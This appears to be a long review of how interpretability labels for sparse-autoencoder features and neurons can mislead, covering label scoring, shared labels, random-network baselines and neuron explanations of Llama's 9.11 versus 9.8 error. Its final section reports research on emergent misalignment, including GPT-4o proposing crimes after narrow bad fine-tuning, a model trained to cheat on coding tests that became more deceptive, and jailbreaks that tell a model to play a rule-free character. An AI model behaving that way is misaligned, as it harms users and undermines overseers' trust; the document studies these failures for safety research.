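If automatic labels fail because the method is careless, careful people should write better ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, compared automatic and human labels in a forum post. They first examined automatic labels for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, the software EleutherAI built for the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues.

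By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text the feature fired on, although the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were plainly wrong. One of these was about short substrings, but its feature fired on tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were correct but unclear or too wordy, including one that used 89 words to describe the dates and times in event announcements. Without those three, the failure rate would be 32%.

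They then built an AI agent that could test its ideas on new texts, steer the model and revise its labels. They also had expert interpretability researchers write labels with Neuronpedia's tools. For 27 features, they could score all three kinds of label.

| Written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
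| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are averages. The experts trail by 14 to 16 points on the averages and by 23 to 27 points on detection.

Results for individual features suggest that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, often struggled to use the experts' labels. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Another expert label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5%, even though it had worked when the researchers tested it by hand. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so this one must have systematically led the scorer to wrong answers.

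The embedding scores also suggest that the experts' labels had the right subject matter, but in a form that the scorer couldn't turn into predictions. The embedding test doesn't require a model to apply the label as a rule, and the experts were less than two points behind on it.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate because they took account of weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much messier than the strong ones. A label that covers weak activations needs qualifications, and these confuse the scorer. This explanation is plausible, but the experts wrote their labels to meet the project's own five criteria, and the claim that these labels are better rests on the same criteria. The study covered 27 features and had no independent test of either set of labels, so the experts may also have been wrong about some features.

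The researchers also see weak evidence of a ceiling that no labelling method can get past, because some features have no short and accurate description. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activity, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for even a tenth. But each group had only five features, and the ceiling could equally come from the scorer. The tests by Tian and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence for the same conclusion, since neither depends on how well a model can apply an expert's label. They do not support the post's stronger claim that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. Only about 6% fired on no more than half of their new texts.

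The experiment is most useful for showing what happens when people choose labels by score. The agent made 45 attempts to reword one label for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It had a steering tool for finding features about the model's next word, but rarely used it because what it found did not count towards the scores. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the best-scoring result. A collection built this way would favour short, unqualified labels over hedged ones, and a short label with a high score gives readers little reason to investigate further.

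A fairer comparison would have people use the competing labels to predict where the feature fires, on close negatives and weak activations as well as on the top examples. It would also show whether a qualified label, which is hard for a small language model to apply, is any easier for a person.

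## One label for 101 features, and labels for untrained networks

A label can accurately predict when a unit fires and still mislead the reader, because many other units may fit the same label or because the unit may not reflect anything the network has learned.

### 235 labels for 722 features

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often different features share a label. This descriptive collision, as McCann calls it, is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings. McCann used labels that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had written by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of how features work together in small language models. The features come from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M.

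The 722 features have 235 distinct labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) share a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" appears on 101 features, which come from both models and from 18 sites, each a combination of a layer and a component such as attention (McCann's text calls them 18 layers). The label omits differences among these features. According to the annotators' notes, some fire in algebra or scientific writing, some fire in several languages, and some predict words such as "are".

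McCann measures the overlap in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits. A label that $n$ features share narrows the choice to those $n$ and leaves $\log_2 n$ bits to find. Averaged over all features, the labels therefore supply

$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 9.50-2.85=6.65\ \text{bits}$$

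where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among $2^{2.85}$, or about seven, equally likely features. "Plural nouns" accounts for a third of that remainder. Averaging logarithms plays down large groups like this one. Going by McCann's list of the commonest labels, a feature picked at random shares its label with at least 19 others on average.

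People confuse features that share a label when they search by label or name a feature only by its label. Two teams that each report a "plural nouns" feature may seem to confirm each other's findings even though they studied different features in different layers. Each feature also has its own number, so nobody looking at a feature's dashboard would confuse it with the other 100.

### Why detection scores miss the overlap

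A detection score depends only on the label and one feature's firing, so it doesn't change if the label also fits a hundred other features. McCann proves a narrow version of this, showing that two features must get the same score if they share a label and fire on exactly the same test texts.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that brings in the other features:

1. For a feature $f$, find the features whose firing overlaps most with it.
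2. For each of these neighbours $g$, pick one text on which only $f$ fires and one on which only $g$ fires.
3. Give a language model $f$'s label and have it rate how likely each text is to make $f$ fire.
4. Count how often the text that activates $f$ gets the higher rating.

Suppose $f$ fires on disease names in medical papers and $g$ on disease names in news reports. The label "disease names" fits both texts, so the model can only guess, and the score will be about 0.5. The label "disease names in medical papers" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes 64 ratings per feature, fewer than the 200 excerpts that Paulo and colleagues used for detection. McCann has not yet tried the test on real features.

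This example also suggests that collision and the precision problem are more closely related than McCann claims. "Disease names" is too broad for $f$, and a detection test with close negatives, such as news reports about diseases, could reveal this. McCann's proof covers the case where both features fire on exactly the same texts. The discrimination score can't tell those features apart either, because no text separates them.

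McCann also suggests a correction that would take less work, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, however accurate the label is. Rewording one copy as "nouns in the plural" would restore that feature's full score.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, ran a related test without labels. They looked at five texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one, and tried to spot the intruder. Across 105 features from a small model, they succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The examples can therefore often distinguish a feature from others, although the intruders were not chosen from similar features, which might have been harder to tell apart. Detection scores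 for the same features correlated with the human results at only 0.48.

### How far the numbers depend on these features

Marks and colleagues collected many of the features to learn how a model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ran pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and kept the features that most affected the verb. They also studied a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions, which probably explains why ten features have the label "she" and nine have "he". Thirteen of the 15 commonest labels mention singular or plural, and they cover 307 of the 722 features. The overlap is much smaller without them:

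| | All features | Without those 13 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 722 | 415 |
| Share with a label in common | 82% | 69% |
| Bits needed | 9.50 | 8.70 |
| Bits left after reading the label | 2.85 | 1.24 |
| Equivalent number of candidates | 7.2 | 2.4 |

Removing the largest groups would lower these figures in any collection, so the right-hand column is not a fair estimate for features in general. It does show that most of the ambiguity comes from the focus on grammatical number, though shared labels are common even without that focus. The feature counts are also slightly inconsistent. McCann lists 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, and removing the one duplicate McCann mentions leaves 746, not 722.

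Other choices make the overlap look smaller than it is. McCann counts only identical wording, so "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as different labels. The 722 features are also a tiny part of the two models' dictionaries, which could contain many more features that fit each label.

McCann did not test machine-written labels but expects them to overlap even more, because the human annotators were experts with plenty of time and data. *SAEExplainer* measured how often machine-written labels were similar for features with very different directions, using 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for those from the paper's own method. These rates aren't comparable with McCann's 82.1%, because they measure something else, but they suggest that the overlap depends heavily on the labeller.

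They also count against McCann's argument that labels inevitably collide because there are too few short ones. Three words from a vocabulary of 1,000 allow a billion combinations. Most of those are nonsense, but labellers could still be far more specific in a few words than they usually are.

Sometimes a shared label is correct. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, an SAE can have several features for nearly the same concept. Researchers can look for such duplicates by comparing the features' directions and checking whether they fire together. McCann accepts that representing one concept in several layers may also serve a function in the model, and that nobody has yet separated these harmless shared labels from misleading ones.

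### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that still had their random starting weights, then labelled and scored the features in the usual way. Such a model has learned nothing about language, so a high score for one of its features can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

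The researchers used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions of them in three ways. The first used the model's weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The third also did this, but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

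The main measure was a fuzzing score, on which guessing gets 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored worse, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random networks in a one-layer model. The title's claim therefore holds best for the larger models, which are closer to the ones people investigate.

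Some labels from the random networks seem to describe real understanding. One feature fired on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Andersen", and its label mentioned nouns with strong connotations related to religion or technology. Another fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. A reader who started from these labels might conclude that the network represents religion or authority, when each feature only responds to one string of letters.

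### What random networks keep

Random networks can produce such features because they still carry information about their input. Every time "Christian" enters the network, it enters as the same list of numbers. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active items from a large set, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ records which items are active. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

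$$Wx=(WD)z$$

Although the directions have changed, $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still find the active items. Real networks have steps that this equation leaves out, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the sparse structure survived those steps and might even become stronger.

A control experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. The label scores fell to about chance, even though the model's weights were trained.

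So a label such as "the word 'small'" can be true of a feature in a random network, but this doesn't show that the network learned the feature or does anything with it. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

The label scores did not reflect one difference between trained and random networks. In trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts. Features in random networks mostly fired on only one or a few tokens, and their labels scored worse when the range was wider. Some features in the trained model had both a wide range and an accurate label. The top examples therefore give readers a rough check. If they all contain the same word, an untrained network could probably have produced the feature too.

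Tests that use known concepts distinguish trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia 1B. The SAEs for the trained version had only slightly higher label scores, but they did much better on most tests of whether features capture concepts the researchers had specified in advance.

Another possible check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and see whether the feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a version of GPT-2 with random weights had high detection scores but did not recur. Failing this check doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because SAEs for trained models can also find substantially different features from different starts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

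### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the directions used to rebuild the activations. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping one of these parts fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values.

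GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and scored the labels by detection, using random texts as counterexamples. Average accuracy was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points.

That baseline is less random than it sounds. "Near" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training can still turn a direction into

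$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

where $r$ is the random start and $w$ is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature fires, and that is what a label describes.

Fixing the encoder is a harder test for labels, because chance then largely decides which texts activate each feature. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so training evidently makes features easier to describe. But 30% of a 73,728-feature dictionary is about 22,000 features, so someone browsing for meaningful labels would find plenty even when the firing patterns are largely random.

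Editing features to change the model's output also did not reliably reveal which SAEs had random parts. In one test, the researchers changed features so that the model would place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72, the one with nearly random directions scored 0.73, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.64. Treating successful steering as confirmation of a label could therefore mislead readers.

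Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend reporting the same scores for random baselines, so readers can see how much of a score depends on training.

### "The model used the X feature"

Explaining a failure by saying that the model used its "X" feature implies that there is only one such feature and that it affected the output. A fluent label isn't evidence for either claim. McCann recommends reading the sentence as "the model used one of the features labelled X", and even that is too strong if nobody has tested whether the feature affected the output.

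The classifier that relied on gender shows that shared labels do not always cause problems. Marks and colleagues trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They identified 67 features that affected its predictions, read the examples for each, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession. Switching off those 55 raised its accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced test. The share of its predictions that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The researchers did not need to tell one "she" feature from another because they wanted to remove them all, and they had estimated each feature's effect before interpreting it.

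Explaining a single failure can require telling apart features with the same meaning. An investigator can switch off the suspected feature and see whether the failure stops. If it continues, the label may still name the right concept, because other features with the same meaning could be sustaining the failure. Switching off the whole group would test this.

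## Neuron labels used to explain why Llama ranked 9.11 above 9.8

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, can mistakenly say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In October 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used this mistake to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that lists the labelled neurons behind a model's answer. Monitor displayed clusters of neurons with titles about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Switching off neurons in those clusters made the model answer correctly.

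The labels suggest that Llama may have ranked 9.11 above 9.8 because it treated the numbers as verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. Whether this explanation is right depends on what the labelled neurons were doing in a question that mentions neither scripture nor terrorism.

### From neurons to cluster titles

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons of this kind in the model. Each neuron got two labels because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions can mean different things. For example, one neuron's activation is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on mentions of the east.

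For each direction, an explainer wrote 25 candidate labels based on 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts from chat logs and web pages. A scorer then used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on 20 more top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and the highest-scoring candidate became the label. Candidates for the same neuron could differ completely. One neuron's candidates included word fragments such as "ab" in "stab", which scored 0.86, and mentions of stability or reliability, which scored 0.08.

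On a sample of 100 neurons, the winning labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert. Transluce had trained the scorer on labels like its own, but its labels also scored higher when an ordinary language model was the scorer, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. These are good results for automatic labels, but the test is similar to the one that so many faulty GPT-2 labels passed. It also uses only five random excerpts, so it could easily fail to show that a neuron labeled "Bible verses" also fires on decimals.

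Choi and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Using Monitor, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also noticed that the neurons that most influence an answer often activate at strengths below the range their labels describe. So the labels may be least reliable for the neurons that someone diagnosing a failure most wants to understand.

Monitor then groups the neurons by their labels. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, describe the procedure:

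1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, shortens each neuron's label.
2. A second model turns the shortened labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. A program groups labels whose lists are similar.
4. GPT-4o mini reads the labels in each group and writes a title for it.

A cluster title is therefore a summary of shortened summaries, and Dasdan and colleagues note that nobody checks it against any neuron's activations. The grouping doesn't use activations either. Two neurons can be put in the same cluster because an explainer described them in similar words, even if they are active on a given question for different reasons.

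Monitor also often lists neurons whose labels don't match the subject of the question. Dasdan and colleagues gave the model 54 moral questions, and only about 5% of the listed neurons had labels about ethics. Some of the other labels referred to details of the scenario, such as the lever in the trolley problem, where pulling a lever saves five people and kills one. Someone looking for the cause of a strange answer will therefore find many unrelated labels that they could pick as the explanation.

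### Three claims in one explanation

The verse explanation combines three claims:

- The neurons affect the answer.
- Their labels correctly describe what they respond to in this question.
- The model made the mistake because it treated the numbers as verses.

Switching the neurons off provides better evidence for the first claim than a label could. But the question has only two possible answers, so almost any change that stops the model from giving the wrong one will make it give the right one. A convincing test would also switch off the same number of randomly chosen neurons that were just as active, and show that this corrects the answer less often.

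It would also need to vary the numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that two other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, nearly always chose the second number when comparing a number in scientific notation with an ordinary one. If switching off some neurons merely made Llama prefer the first number or the shorter one, it would answer "9.8 or 9.11" correctly without comparing the values. Reversing the order would reveal a preference for the first number, and a pair such as 9.2 and 9.35 would reveal a preference for the shorter one.

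Even a perfect version of this test would not show whether the second and third claims are true, because the answer would have changed in the same way if the neurons' label had been "plural nouns".

The labels deserve some credit for leading Transluce to neurons that mattered. If intervening on neurons chosen by label corrects the answer more often than intervening on random ones, the labels must have picked out neurons with something relevant in common. But those neurons might be responding to pairs of numbers, which are everywhere in Bible references, rather than to the Bible itself, and the intervention would work just as well.

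A later Transluce project tested the same neuron labels in a way that gives more evidence about their content. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause such a specific change, so the result supports the "Texas" label as well as the neurons' influence on the answer.

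The "state" label failed the test, since changing that group of neurons didn't change the model's top answer. The researchers had also chosen the 23 neurons partly because their labels made sense. Still, the Dallas question allowed many different wrong answers, and another label predicted which kind the model would give. The choice between 9.8 and 9.11 has only one wrong answer, so it can't test a label in this way.

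### Scripture that is not in the question

A neuron labelled "Bible verses" might be active on a question about decimals for two broad reasons. The neuron may respond to something the label leaves out, or the numbers may have triggered a hidden association with scripture inside the model, even though the text doesn't mention it. A reader who sees only the label will naturally think of the hidden association, because the label gives them the concept of scripture and no alternative explanation.

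The invented unit described earlier shows how easily this can go wrong. It fired on 200 of 10,000 snippets, and 80 of those firings were off-label. Suppose that the unit is a Bible neuron and that a hidden association makes it fire as often as real scripture does, which is 48% of the time in the example. It also fires on 80 of the 9,750 snippets that don't fit its label, or 0.8%. When it fires on a question about decimals, the odds are

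$$\frac{P(\text{association}\mid\text{fires})}{P(\text{no association}\mid\text{fires})}=\frac{0.48}{0.0082}\times\frac{P(\text{association})}{P(\text{no association})}$$

The firing multiplies the odds of a hidden association by about 58, but those odds were probably low beforehand, since few people would have expected a question about decimals to involve scripture. A prior probability of 1% rises to only 37%, and one of 0.1% rises to about 5%, so off-label firing remains the more likely explanation in both cases.

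A cluster of Bible neurons may be little stronger evidence than a single one. If two such neurons fired independently, they would raise a probability of 1% to 97%. But neurons in a cluster have similar labels because their top-activating examples were similar, so they may well share the same off-label trigger.

Llama also has so many neurons that if each one fired on 0.8% of texts unrelated to its label, about 3,800 would fire off-label on any given question. Real rates depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as firing, because these neurons are hardly ever at exactly zero. But among thousands of off-label firings, some would probably form a cluster with a suggestive title, and people would remember that cluster rather than the dull ones.

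A more plausible explanation for this cluster than chance alone is that the neurons respond to the form of the text, since Bible verses and September 11 are both obviously connected with the numbers in the question. Verse references, times, dates, software versions and decimals can all consist of two small numbers with a mark between them. If a neuron responds to that pattern but fires most strongly on verse references, its top examples will all be biblical and its label will be "Bible verses". The label "days of the week" was too narrow in the same way, because the GPT-2 neuron it described also fired on websites after the word "on".

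A neuron that fires on text its label doesn't describe could still cause the mistake. Choi and colleagues suggest that some neurons may misfire because they store several concepts at once, and that such neurons could cause errors. Suppose a decimal activates a neuron because of how it is written, and later layers then respond as they would to a Bible verse. The label would misdescribe what activated the neuron but correctly describe its effect, so off-label firing alone doesn't rule out the verse explanation.

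### Other explanations of the same mistake

The verse explanation is less compelling because simpler explanations could account for the error. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to the way models divide text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 higher because 11 is greater than 9. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) present experimental evidence that models represent each digit of a number separately instead of representing its overall value, which could also cause errors in comparisons.

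Neither account involves Bible verses, but both predict that Llama will rank 9.11 above 9.8, as the verse account does, so we can't use the wrong answer alone to distinguish the three.

The most detailed rival explanation for the same model comes from Sandoval (2025), who reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that the mistake depends on the prompt's format. Llama always got the question wrong when "Q:" came before it and "A:" after it, and nearly always in its official chat format, but always got it right in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:".

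Sandoval then looked for a component that could repair the error. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and each layer of Llama has 32 of them. Sandoval recorded the output of the layer 10 heads while the model processed the plain format, then inserted it while the model processed the failing format, and this repaired the answer. Any eight of the even-numbered heads were enough, seven were too few, and the odd-numbered heads never worked.

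The evidence for this is narrower than it looks. Sandoval repeated many tests 1,000 times, but with settings under which the model always picks its most probable next word, so the repetitions add very little. An appendix also gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the example of the format that works. A clean division between odd and even heads would be surprising, because their numbering is arbitrary, and it rests almost entirely on one pair of numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs:

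| Numbers | Plain format | "Q:" and "A:" format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

The repair succeeded for 80% of the pairs according to the text, but according to the table, only two pairs needed it and it worked for one.

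The table is more useful for checking the other explanations. In all five pairs, the smaller decimal would be the later verse, so a model that read such numbers as verses should get all five wrong. Llama got three right in the failing format. The token explanation has the same problem, because 8.12 would split in the same way as 9.11. Both failures involve a number ending in .11, so something about 11 might matter, but two cases are too few to tell. The verse explanation could still hold if only some numbers evoke verses, but it would then have to explain why 9.11 does and 8.12 doesn't.

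The effect of the format is also hard to explain on either account. In the plain format, the model answers correctly even though the numbers are the same and look just as much like verses. The format could change how strongly the Bible neurons fire or how much they affect later layers, and recording the neurons in both formats would show whether their activity differs. If they are just as active when the model answers correctly, their activity alone can't explain its wrong answers.

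These accounts conflict only if one of them is taken to be the whole cause, as in "the model got it wrong because it was reading Bible verses". An answer can depend on both attention heads and neurons, since the heads in layer 10 help determine which neurons fire in that layer and later ones. Digits, tokens and formats could all contribute too. One way to connect two of the accounts would be to apply Sandoval's repair and check whether the Bible neurons stop firing.

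Work on other comparisons suggests that the model may have had the right answer available. Yuchi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to compare numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The model chose correctly only 55% of the time, but a simple classifier could identify the right order from the model's internal activity 95% of the time. They note that this shows what the activity encodes, not what the model uses. They also report that models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, so the error with 9.8 and 9.11 probably isn't due to a general inability to compare decimals.

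Sandoval's study also has a labelling problem. Sandoval names SAE features "magnitude comparator", "length confusion" and "error blocker" based on when they are active, but acknowledges that no causal test supports these names. "Error blocker" is especially risky because it describes a role in the failure rather than a kind of text, so a reader who accepts the name has already accepted part of the explanation.

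### Rupees and the letter r

A Monitor user described a similar diagnosis in a comment on Transluce's launch announcement. The user asked Llama "How many rs are in berry?", to which it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, and the user connected these with "Rs", an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed the neurons, the model correctly answered two.

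Here the label is more directly linked to the prompt, which contains the letters "rs". But a neuron could respond to those letters without representing money, much as a feature in an untrained network can respond to "Stark" without representing authority. Asking how many times the letter r occurs in "berry" would pose the same task without the abbreviation. If the model still answered zero, an association with rupees would be an unlikely cause.

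The comment covers only one word and includes no comparison with other neurons. The user had also been trying to debug letter counting with SAEs for some time before this attempt succeeded, and people are more likely to report attempts that work.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of counting errors that doesn't involve currency. The researchers asked several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, how often a letter occurs in a word. Simple classifiers could usually read the correct count from the models' internal activity, even when the models answered incorrectly. The last layers then shifted probability away from the correct count and towards a habitual answer.

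That makes the repair in the "berry" case less impressive. Llama models in these tests spread their answers almost evenly over one, two and three, and most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between one and two. If suppressing some neurons merely made Llama guess again, it might say "two" between a third and half of the time. The late-layer account doesn't rule out that rupee neurons contributed, because Datta and colleagues tested different prompts and did not look for such neurons, but it does make one corrected answer weak evidence for them.

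### Tests that would separate the readings

The cheapest test needs no intervention. It separates the subject of scripture from the form of a verse reference and checks which of them makes the Bible neurons fire:

| Text | If the neuron follows scripture | If it follows two numbers and a mark |
|---|---|---|
| A psalm quoted without its number | Fires | Silent |
| "The eleventh verse of the ninth chapter of John" | Fires | Silent |
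| "Version 9.11 fixes a fault in version 9.8" | Mostly silent | Fires |
| "The train leaves at 9.11" | Mostly silent | Fires |

The middle column includes "mostly" because a hidden association could occur in these sentences too, although a clear context such as software or trains should weaken it. The activations should be about as strong as those in the question Llama got wrong, since a neuron may respond to scripture at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones.

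This test would settle whether the label describes the neurons, but not whether a confusion with Bible verses caused the mistake. To test that, researchers could start with a prompt layout in which the model compares the decimals correctly. They could record the Bible neurons' activations while the model answers "Which comes later, John 9:8 or John 9:11?", insert them into the decimal question, and see whether the mistake appears. They could then repeat the experiment with a question about software versions 9.8 and 9.11.

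If activity from the verse question caused the mistake and activity from the version question did not, the test would strongly support the verse explanation. If both caused it, the neurons would seem to carry a way of ordering numbered parts that verses and versions share, and "Bible verses" would name one example of it. If neither did, the neurons could still matter to the original answer, but this test would give no reason to think scripture was involved.

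## Naming the features behind emergent misalignment at OpenAI

Emergent misalignment happens when a language model that has been trained further on bad advice about one narrow subject begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

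Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training models on insecure code. OpenAI researchers then searched for the SAE features behind it, raised and lowered individual features, and read the resulting answers. Unlike in the 9.11 case, the questions were open-ended, so the content of the answers could support or contradict a label.

### Steering first, labels second

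Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o before and after training on nine bad datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained obviously wrong advice in eight fields, such as health and law. The SAE had 2.1 million features and covered the model's middle layer. The search had four steps:

1. Run the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, such as asking what they would do as ruler of the world, and average each feature's activation.
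2. Rank the features by how much that average rose after the bad training, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these features and have another model grade the answers for malicious or illegal content.
4. Read the top-activating examples of the ten features with the strongest effect.

The labels came last, so a suspicious-sounding label couldn't help a feature get into the final ten. Users of Monitor work in the opposite order, starting from cluster titles and then testing the neurons in those clusters.

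Each feature's number is its rank in the second step. Feature #10 had the strongest effect, raising GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57%. Steering the models trained on bad data away from this feature reduced their misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal information.

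### One feature with two names

The feature that the blog post calls "misaligned persona" is almost certainly feature #10 in the paper, which the paper calls "toxic persona". Both texts present it as the feature that controls emergent misalignment most strongly, and both show the same top example, a wartime transcript in which a German pilot named Budde jokes about attacking buildings. A reader could still take the two names for two features, because the paper also uses "misaligned persona" for a group that includes several features for sarcasm.

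"Toxic" describes the texts that activate the feature. On web pages, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on offensive requests. The label fits some texts only loosely. One top example comes from an article about the Ernies, Australian awards for sexist remarks, and the article quotes toxic speech to criticise it.

"Misaligned" describes the feature's role in the failure, as "error blocker" did in Sandoval's study, but here steering supports the name. Among models trained on good or bad advice and code, the increase in the feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature tracked misalignment less closely in other models. It became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on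 other tests. It was hardly active in models that gave misaligned and often garbled answers after training on human-written text.

The label "persona" is based mainly on two observations. First, the feature fires strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation was higher on a prompt of this kind than on another type of jailbreak 93% of the time. Second, when Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the feature, the answers sounded like those of a comically evil character.

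### From changed activity to estimated effect

A rise in a feature's activity is weak evidence that the feature caused the misbehaviour. Training that makes a model misbehave can also change its tone or format, and the features for all of these will become more active. The misbehaviour can also raise a feature's activity. For example, once a model has started writing a plan for a crime, features about crime will be active. And a feature that was already active can become important without a large rise in activity, if later layers start to respond to it differently.

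OpenAI ranked features by how much their activity rose and searched the top 1,000 for steering effects. The ten with the strongest effects ranked between 10th and 573rd, so they included none of the nine features whose activity rose most. The search could also have missed features below the top 1,000 that had strong effects.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by their estimated effect on the answer instead. Ideally, they would reset one feature to its average level while the model read the prompt and measure how much less likely the bad answer became. That would take a separate run for each of about two million features, so they estimated all the effects from the slope of the model's loss:

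$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The loss is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability, and $g_t$ is how quickly the loss changes as the activations change. The second bracket measures how far the activations are above their average in the feature's direction, and the first measures how much each unit of that difference affects the loss. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as changing linearly with the activations.

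Suppose one feature is five units above its usual level but has no effect on the loss, while another is one unit above its usual level and lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit. The first scores 0 and the second scores 0.2, although a ranking by activity would put the first higher.

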